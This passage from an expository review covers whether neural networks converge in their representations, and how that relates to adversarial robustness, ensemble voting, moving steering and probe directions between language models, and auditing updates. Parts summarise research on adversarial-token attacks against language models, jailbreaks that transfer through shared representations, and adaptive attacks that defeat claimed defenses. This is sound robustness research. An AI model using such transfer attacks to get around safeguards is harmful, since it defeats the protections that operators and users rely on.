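They conclude that the same items are increasingly close neighbors in better models, but that there is little evidence that the overall arrangement or exact distances match. They call this narrower claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student. Results for video networks were similar, although neighbor overlap rose clearly only in the larger ones.

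These corrections are less of a problem for the evidence on robust image networks. Klabunde and colleagues compared the same architectures at the same layer for every ε, so width and the number of comparisons didn't change with robustness, although the effective dimension could. If robust networks' activations vary along fewer directions, their chance level of CKA is lower, and the rise on ImageNet would be slightly larger after calibration.

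### Disputes over what converges

The loss of the CKA trend depends partly on how the calibration works. Shi and colleagues found that the threshold for a maximum over layers tracks the highest chance level among all pairs of layers, even if the maximum comes from a different pair. Suppose the most similar pair scores 0.6 and would score 0.2 by chance, while another pair would score 0.5 by chance. The calibration then uses a threshold near 0.5 and reduces the score of 0.6 to about 0.2. If researchers had chosen the most similar pair in advance, the threshold would have been near 0.2 and the calibrated score about 0.5.

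Shi and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size in four model families, again taking the maximum over layers and averaging over several vision networks.

| Family of language models | Raw CKA | Calibrated CKA |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they fixed the layers in advance, either halfway through the networks or at the end, calibrated CKA still rose with size wherever raw CKA did. They therefore leave open whether the overall arrangement converges. The evidence is thin because they had only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA.

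The trend with model size is also sensitive to small choices of method, even for neighbor overlap, where it survives calibration. Halfway through the layers of the BLOOMZ models, CKA and neighbor overlap both rose with size when Shi and colleagues limited extreme activations before scaling each representation to length 1, as Huh and colleagues had done. When they only scaled the representations, both trends reversed, to −1.00 for CKA and −0.92 for neighbor overlap.

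You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that the important distinction is between which items are related and how far apart they are. They linked all the items in each representation into a tree with the shortest total length, and found that larger models increasingly agreed on the links. Agreement was weaker when the lengths also had to match. They take the shared links as evidence of convergence beyond local neighborhoods, but Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of these links join an item to its nearest neighbor, so the tree mostly repeats the neighbor comparison.

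Neighbor overlap also depends on the size of the collection. When *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) increased the collection from 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions to 15 million, the overlap of the ten nearest neighbors fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, the nearest item to a photograph of a car may be the only other car. In a large one, the nearest item may be a car in the same pose for a vision network, but a caption about the same model of car for a language model.

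Overlap stayed stable when the neighborhoods were kept at 1% of the collection as it grew. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in overlap to the change in the neighborhoods' scale, because the ten nearest of 15 million items are much closer than the ten nearest of 1,024. The two groups largely agree that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

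Networks trained on the same kind of data agree much more. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. Koepke and colleagues also compared how six language models ranked the similarity of captions within each ImageNet class, and found rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, even between models from different families.

That is very high for models without robust training, but it was measured on ordinary inputs. Nanda and colleagues found that two standard networks can look almost identical on such inputs and still share far fewer invariances than robust ones. None of these measurements of the effect of scale used inverted inputs, so features that usually occur together could account for much of the similarity.

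### Whether larger networks also become more robust

If scale and robustness made networks converge for the same reason, larger networks should withstand attacks better. Larger language models do so only sometimes. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues trained Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion to classify text. They then attacked the models by adding a short string of tokens chosen to cause an error.

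On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words. The models had no safety training. Most did well on unaltered text at every size, so differences in basic ability can't explain the whole pattern.

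When trained against attacks, larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to become robust, although they used more computation. Size therefore seems to make robustness easier to learn, but not to produce it without that training.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar result for reward models, which score the answers of other language models. It compares versions with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, none of them known to have had adversarial training. The 3-billion-parameter version was generally the most robust, and one type of attack worked better the larger the model was.

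Experiments on the Pythia language models come closest to a joint test of similarity and robustness. Shi and colleagues found that larger Pythia models were more similar to vision networks, even after calibration, while Howe and colleagues found that larger ones were not reliably more robust. This suggests that networks can converge without becoming robust, but the two groups studied different versions of the models, since Howe and colleagues had trained theirs further for classification. Shi and colleagues also measured similarity to vision networks, not between language models.

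Hoak and colleagues measured both robustness and similarity in the same networks, but they measured similarity to biological vision. Robustness may also depend on size differently in vision networks than in language models. Earlier studies reviewed by Howe and colleagues found that vision networks were more robust when they were larger or trained with more data, though size alone did not make them fully robust.

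### Moving directions between language models

A more direct way to compare language models is to find a direction in one model's activations and test whether it works in another. A direction can serve as a probe, which detects a concept by computing a weighted sum of the activations. Researchers can also add the direction to the activations while the model runs to steer its output, for example to make it more positive.

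Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared three models from different developers: LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They ran the models on the same neutral sentences and fitted a linear map, plus a constant, from each model's activations to each other model's. To move a steering direction δ or a probe w from model A to model B, they used:

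$$\delta_B=M_{A\to B}\,\delta_A,\qquad w_B=M_{B\to A}^{\top}\,w_A$$

Steering changes a model's activations, so a shift from model A must go through the map from A to B before it is added to B's activations. A probe takes activations as input, so B's activations must go through the map from B to A before A's probe can be applied with its original weights.

For truthfulness and sentiment, the moved probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Performance here is the probability that a probe ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so chance is 0.5. For example, if the target's own probe scored 0.90 and the moved probe scored 0.84, the moved probe would keep 0.34/0.40, or 85%.

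Steering kept less of its effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, but only three comparisons met the criteria that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance for a clear result. The other nine were inconclusive.

Within each model, the best direction for probing also differed from the best one for steering. Suppose the average activations for true and false statements differ by 1 along each of two directions, but the variance within each group is 1 along the first and 0.1 along the second. The best linear probe gives the second direction ten times the weight of the first. The difference between the averages, a common choice for steering, weights them equally. Two models can therefore have similar probes for a concept but respond differently when someone steers it.

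These maps were fitted without labels for truth or sentiment, so they could not simply learn to produce the right answer, as a stitching layer trained to match labels can. But a map fitted to ordinary sentences can still rely on features that usually appear together, much as a stitching layer can turn cat tails into ears. Sadeghi and Becker therefore say their test measures what a direction does in another model, not whether the two representations are identical.

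Other attempts to move directions between models have had mixed success. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that steering directions usually had similar effects when moved between models of different sizes within the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families. Transfer within a family is less surprising than transfer between models from different developers, since models in one family tend to have similar designs and training. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), the moved directions could make a model answer in some languages but not others, and they worked less well for instructions about format.

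Directions can also transfer between models of different kinds of data. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, found safety directions in language models and moved them into image and video generators, where they made the output safer even though the map used to move them was fitted only to harmless data. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes a stricter test that uses a rotation, which, unlike a general linear map, can't stretch some directions and shrink others. It concludes that language and vision models agree approximately.

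*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that an input that defeats one language model's safeguards is more likely to defeat another's when the two models represent ordinary text similarly.

### Training language models toward a chosen representation

Most evidence on image networks concerns whether robust training changes similarity. In language models, the clearest result concerns the reverse question, whether similarity to people affects robustness. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, started from the theory that people organize concepts around typical cases. For example, people might consider robbery a more typical case of harm than a broken promise. Across 23 language models, the models' representations often failed to separate opposed moral categories or to reflect how typical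 each case was. The problem persisted in larger models and at different stages of safety training.

The group then trained models in two ways on the same 251,334 human moral judgments. Standard training, which optimizes the models' answers directly, taught them the intended judgments but hardly changed how they represented moral categories, and it made them more vulnerable to adversarial inputs. The second method instead adjusted the models' representations to match the categories in the human judgments. It improved their explicit judgments less but made them consistently more robust across several model sizes and kinds of attack.

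Because both methods used the same judgments, the extra robustness can't come from better data. The result suggests that how a representation is organized can affect robustness, and that correct answers reveal little about that organization. But Li and colleagues compared models with human judgments, not with each other. Models trained toward the same human categories might become more alike in that respect while still differing in most others.

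A network can become more robust by copying a robust network's representation. *BIRD* describes training a student network to match the structure of a teacher's representation. In image classification, the method improved accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images by up to 18% over the next best method, even with a teacher 25 times smaller than the student. Across more than 400 teacher-student pairs, three properties of the teacher's representation explained up to 85% of the variation in how well the transfer worked. The method also improved safety training in language models.

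No published study appears to have tested whether adversarially trained language models are more alike than ordinary ones of the same size, which would be the counterpart of the image experiments. No study appears to have measured how both robustness and similarity between networks change with size in one set of language models. Image inversion is hard to apply to text, because text consists of discrete tokens that gradient descent can't adjust by small amounts.

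Pythia would suit such a study, since it comes in many sizes and some versions differ only in their random seed. Researchers could train pairs of these models with and without attacks, then compare them at layers chosen in advance, using calibrated scores. They could also test whether directions transfer more easily between the robust models. Repeating this at several sizes would separate the effect of scale from that of robust training.

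## What this means for building reliable systems

Similarity between networks can help or hurt an organization that needs a reliable classifier. The organization can study one network closely and apply the findings to others, which works best if the networks are alike. But if it runs several networks and lets them vote, similarity is a drawback, because voting works best when the networks rarely make the same mistake.

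### Votes and common failures

Suppose three networks each mislabel 10% of images, and a majority vote fails whenever at least two of them are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, exactly two are wrong on 2.7% of images and all three on 0.1%, so the vote fails on 2.8%. If the networks instead share one outcome on half of the images, all being right or all being wrong, the vote fails on 6.4%. With p as each network's error rate and s as the share of images with a common outcome, the vote's error rate is:

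$$s\,p+(1-s)\,(3p^2-2p^3)$$

Real networks share many mistakes. Hwang and colleagues combined their 69 standard ImageNet networks by averaging the scores for each label. Across all 2,346 pairs, combining less similar networks reduced the error more, though the correlation between similarity and error reduction was only −0.32. They also sorted the networks into ten groups of similar ones. The table shows how far each combination's error fell below its members' average error.

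| Networks combined | All from one group | Each from a different group | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.13% | 7.84% | 7.78% |
| 3 | 10.17% | 11.20% | 11.11% |
| 5 | 12.58% | 14.11% | 14.01% |

These gains are small. If three networks each had an error rate of 20%, which is typical of this collection, and made independent mistakes, a vote among them would cut the error by 48%. A cut of 11% corresponds to an s of about three quarters, although the comparison is rough because averaging scores differs from voting. Choosing networks for their diversity was also barely better than choosing them at random.

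Robust networks agree less on the labels of ordinary images, which might help when they vote, but their lower accuracy can easily outweigh any gain from independence. The CIFAR-10 networks that Klabunde and colleagues trained with an ε of 1 had an average error rate of 30%. Even if three such networks made fully independent mistakes, their majority vote would be wrong on 21.6% of ordinary images, while single standard networks in the same study were wrong on an average of 12%.

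### Perturbations that fool several networks

To defeat a majority vote of three networks, an attacker needs one perturbation that fools two of them. Robust training makes each network harder to fool, but it may also make the networks more likely to fail together. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *LOTOS*, found this trade-off in ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. Instead of using adversarial training, they made the networks robust by lowering the Lipschitz constant, which is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. As they lowered it, each network withstood attacks better, but the perturbations that did fool one network fooled the others more often.

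Suppose this kind of training cuts the success rate of attacks on one network from 90% to 40%, but raises the share of successful attacks that also fool a second network from 30% to 60%. The share of all attacks that fool both networks then falls only from 27% to 24%.

To explain the trade-off, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues prove a limit on how differently two networks F and G can respond to a perturbation δ of size ε. If L is the Lipschitz constant of each network's loss, the losses R satisfy:

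$$|R_F(x+\delta)-R_G(x+\delta)|\;\le\;2L\epsilon+|R_F(x)-R_G(x)|$$

When L is small, two networks that do equally well on the original image must do almost equally well on the perturbed one. The perturbation could fool both or neither, so the formula alone does not predict more transfer. The evidence for the trade-off is the measured rise in transfer.

One remedy is to train the networks in an ensemble together, with a penalty when matching layers in two networks amplify the same directions. This raised the ensemble's robust accuracy by 6 percentage points against attacks made without access to its networks, and by up to 10.7 points when added to earlier methods.

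According to *Learning from Peers* (2025), those earlier methods mainly aim to make the networks' outputs more varied and to make perturbations transfer less. One of them, DVERGE, trains the networks to rely on different non-robust features. If the filter account is right, adversarial training leaves fewer such features to divide among the networks, so strong robustness and diversity may be hard to combine.

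The size of the benefit also depends on the attacker. *CEAR* (2026) reports that attacks on a diversified group of networks succeeded 46% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 60.10% for an earlier group and 96.56% for a single network with randomized smoothing. But the attacks on the groups targeted one member at a time, while those on the single network targeted it directly. An attacker who optimized against all members at once would probably succeed more often.

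The network used to make the attacks matters too, because perturbations made on slightly robust networks transfer better than those made on standard ones. A common way to improve transfer is to resize the image at random during the attack. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) finds that this helps when the source network is standard but often reduces transfer when it is robust. A tester who uses random resizing with a robust source can therefore overrate a defense.

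### Counting the attacks needed

A system's owner may care most about how many different attacks are needed to defeat most of the networks in use. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, turn this number into a score. For a given image, they look for the smallest set of perturbations that together fool a chosen share of the networks, then divide its size by the number of networks. If the goal is to fool eight networks out of ten, the score is 0.1 when one perturbation fools eight and 0.8 when every perturbation fools only one.

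Finding the smallest set is too slow in general, so a faster method attacks all the networks at once, sets aside those that fail, and repeats with the rest. This can overestimate the score because the attack may miss a better perturbation.

One study compared three groups of classifiers for handwritten digits. The networks in the first group differed only in initialization. Those in the second also differed in training data and settings, and those in the third differed in architecture as well. The third group took the most perturbations to fool. This fits the finding by Hwang and colleagues that architecture adds more diversity than training does, but some of the difference could come from individual networks that were harder to fool.

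A second experiment rules out that explanation more convincingly. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues took 20 networks from the most diverse group and trained them further on 240,000 digits labeled by a single ResNet-18. The number of perturbations needed to fool 85% of them fell substantially, while attacks on individual networks succeeded about as often as before. The networks had acquired shared weaknesses that testing each one alone would miss. The researchers found a similar loss of diversity in language models trained on the outputs of the same teacher model.

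### Interpretability and auditing

If robust networks share features, a researcher who works out how one network recognizes dogs could expect much of the explanation to hold for others. Klabunde and colleagues think this is partly realistic, given their results on inverted images. They suggest identifying which parts of networks are universal, since those parts would be of general interest. The rest might be worth studying only in especially important networks.

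An auditor would still need to study the classifiers separately. They might establish that two networks both detect a cat's ears and tail without knowing how either would label a cat whose tail is hidden. Retraining the classifiers makes the networks' labels differ less often, but somewhat reduces accuracy and robustness. Each classifier is a single linear layer, so its weights are fairly easy to inspect once the features are known.

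Lower accuracy also limits the approach. Klabunde and colleagues expect that networks with much higher ε would be even more alike but less accurate, perhaps so inaccurate that findings about them would barely apply to the networks people use. The low shared invariance between robust and standard networks also suggests that findings about one may not apply to the other.

Auditors also look for rare failures, and averages are a poor guide to those. Robust networks with high average shared invariance can still differ sharply on images chosen to expose their differences, so an explanation from one network is only a hypothesis about another until it is tested there.

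### Robust networks as starting points

Developers with little data often start from a network trained on ImageNet. They can keep its layers fixed and train only a new classifier, or they can fine-tune it by training all its weights further on the new task. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compares standard and robust networks on 12 tasks, using both methods. The table shows accuracy on unaltered images for four of the tasks and the average over all 12.

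| Task | Fixed layers, robust | Fixed layers, standard | Fine-tuned, robust | Fine-tuned, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.50% | 81.29% | 98.70% | 97.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.16% | 60.08% | 89.22% | 86.20% |
| Aircraft models | 44.24% | 38.52% | 86.26% | 86.19% |
| Flowers | 92.05% | 91.83% | 96.94% | 97.13% |
| Average of 12 tasks | 73.6% | 68.5% | 87.3% | 86.6% |

The robust networks were less accurate than standard networks on ImageNet but usually as good or better on the new tasks. Their advantage was large on some tasks when the layers were kept fixed, but small after fine-tuning. They were also better starting points for locating objects in photographs.

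Salman and colleagues chose the best ε for each task in one set of training runs and measured accuracy in another, so lucky runs do not explain the result. The best value was 3 for CIFAR-10, 1 for CIFAR-100 and about a tenth as large for most other tasks. The researchers suspect that tasks with fine distinctions need a smaller ε. If two classes differed only by 0.5 in the brightness of one pixel, a network trained to ignore changes of up to 1 would ignore that difference too. The tasks behaved much more alike when the researchers shrank all the images to the resolution of CIFAR-10 and then enlarged them again, which supports this explanation.

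Ordinary accuracy still mattered for robust networks. Among six architectures trained with an ε of 3, accuracy on ImageNet explained 97% of the variation in accuracy when reused on CIFAR-10. The best starting point would therefore be a network that is both robust and accurate.

These results show that robust features are useful for other tasks, as one would expect if they captured general properties of images, but not that different robust networks have the same features. The benefit may not come from robustness itself. *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better* (2022) finds that more robust networks sometimes do worse on new kinds of data, and attributes the benefit to constraints on the feature layers in general, of which adversarial training is one example.

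A network can also be accurate on a new task without being robust on it. Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, found that networks made robust on ImageNet lost their robustness when all their layers were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. More robustness carries over when the layers are kept fixed. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports that a network's vulnerability on ImageNet strongly predicts how vulnerable it will be with a new linear classifier. These results fit Siddiqui and Breuel's finding that retraining a robust network's early layers in the ordinary way removes its robustness.

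Developers who want both full fine-tuning and high robustness have to include attacks in the fine-tuning, which can take ten times as long. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning against a one-step attack took a quarter of the time needed with PGD and lowered robust accuracy by an average of only 0.39 percentage points at an L-infinity ε of 4, and 1.39 points at 8.

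### Checking an update

A new version of a network can be more accurate than the old one and still respond to changes that the old one ignored. Nanda and colleagues propose STIR, their score for shared invariance, as a check that could matter to safety regulators. A developer would calculate it twice, using each version once as the reference.

A low STIR(new | old), where the old version is the reference, means that the new version responds to input changes that did not affect the old one. A low STIR(old | new) means that the new version is unaffected by changes the old one responded to, which could be just as dangerous. Unlike an ordinary test, STIR doesn't require anyone to list the relevant changes in advance.

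Similarity scores need a baseline. A score of 0.6 after an update would be normal for a standard ResNet-18, since changing the initialization alone lowers the score that much, but it would be a warning for a robust ResNet-18, which usually scores about 0.93. Changing the training method can also lower the score to about 0.5 without making the network less robust.

A high score is not always desirable, because some of the old version's invariances may be faults. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, STIR(new | old) would be 0.41 for an update from a standard network to a robust one and 0.51 for the reverse. By this score alone, an update that lost all robustness would look safer than one that gained it. The check can show that something has changed, but developers also need to test accuracy and robustness directly. Nanda and colleagues also suggest training a new version to keep the old one's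 invariances, but they leave this for future work.

### The cost of robustness

Robust networks would be more attractive for all these uses if they were more accurate and took less compute to train. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, tests them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The table shows results from April 2026 for an L-infinity ε of 8 brightness steps.

| Network | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
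|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' robust network | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, highest-ranked robust network | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, highest-ranked robust network | 75.22% | 42.66% |

Making networks robust now reduces their ordinary accuracy only slightly on CIFAR-10, although the best standard networks make almost no mistakes on it. The loss is still large on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Two networks that are each 93.68% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images must agree on at least 87% of them, so networks this accurate would also give a cleaner test of whether robustness makes predictions converge.

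The leading CIFAR-10 network comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks of many sizes on 5 to 100 million synthetic images and fitted formulas that predict the loss. For images of perfect quality, with N as the number of weights and D as the number of training images, the main formula is:

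$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but the constant E remains. The fitted formula showed that earlier work had trained networks that were too large on too little data. A network less than a third the size of the previous best network, trained on more data with the same amount of computation, outperformed it by about 1 percentage point.

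The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level with 2024 methods would take about 10^30 operations, roughly a billion times as many as the leading network needed. Scaling alone is therefore not a practical solution, though better methods could lower the estimate.

To learn why accuracy would level off, three members of the team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked images that the leading network misclassified. They could not reliably recognize the original class in 727 of them, because the attack had blurred the object or made it look like something else. If people classified all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked images would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. Removing the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The study was small, but it suggests that part of the remaining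 gap comes from a fault in the test.

It also identifies a common failure that adding more networks would not fix. In 39% of the 727 images, the network and most of the viewers gave the same wrong label. A person checking the network's answers would probably miss those errors.

### Why similarity is no certificate

Similarity is a comparison between two networks, while robustness concerns how one network responds to the worst change an attacker can find. Nanda and colleagues found standard networks with nearly perfect CKA scores and no robust accuracy. They also found similarly robust networks that shared only some invariances.

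Similarity to a network known to be robust would not be enough to show that a second network is robust either. Suppose that under every allowed perturbation, the robust network's score for the correct label stays at least 1 above any other score, and each of the second network's scores stays within 0.4 of the corresponding score in the first. The second network's lead is then at least 0.2, so it is robust too. But this argument requires checking the 0.4 limit under every allowed perturbation. CKA, STIR and prediction agreement are averages over a sample of images, and an attacker needs only one perturbation that the sample missed.

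Even a direct attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. According to RobustBench, a later method called MeanSparse appeared to raise the leading CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to the method reduced it to 73.10%, below the original network's accuracy. Another network fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the testers also used perturbations made on the robust network it was based on, so the similarity between the two networks helped the attacker.
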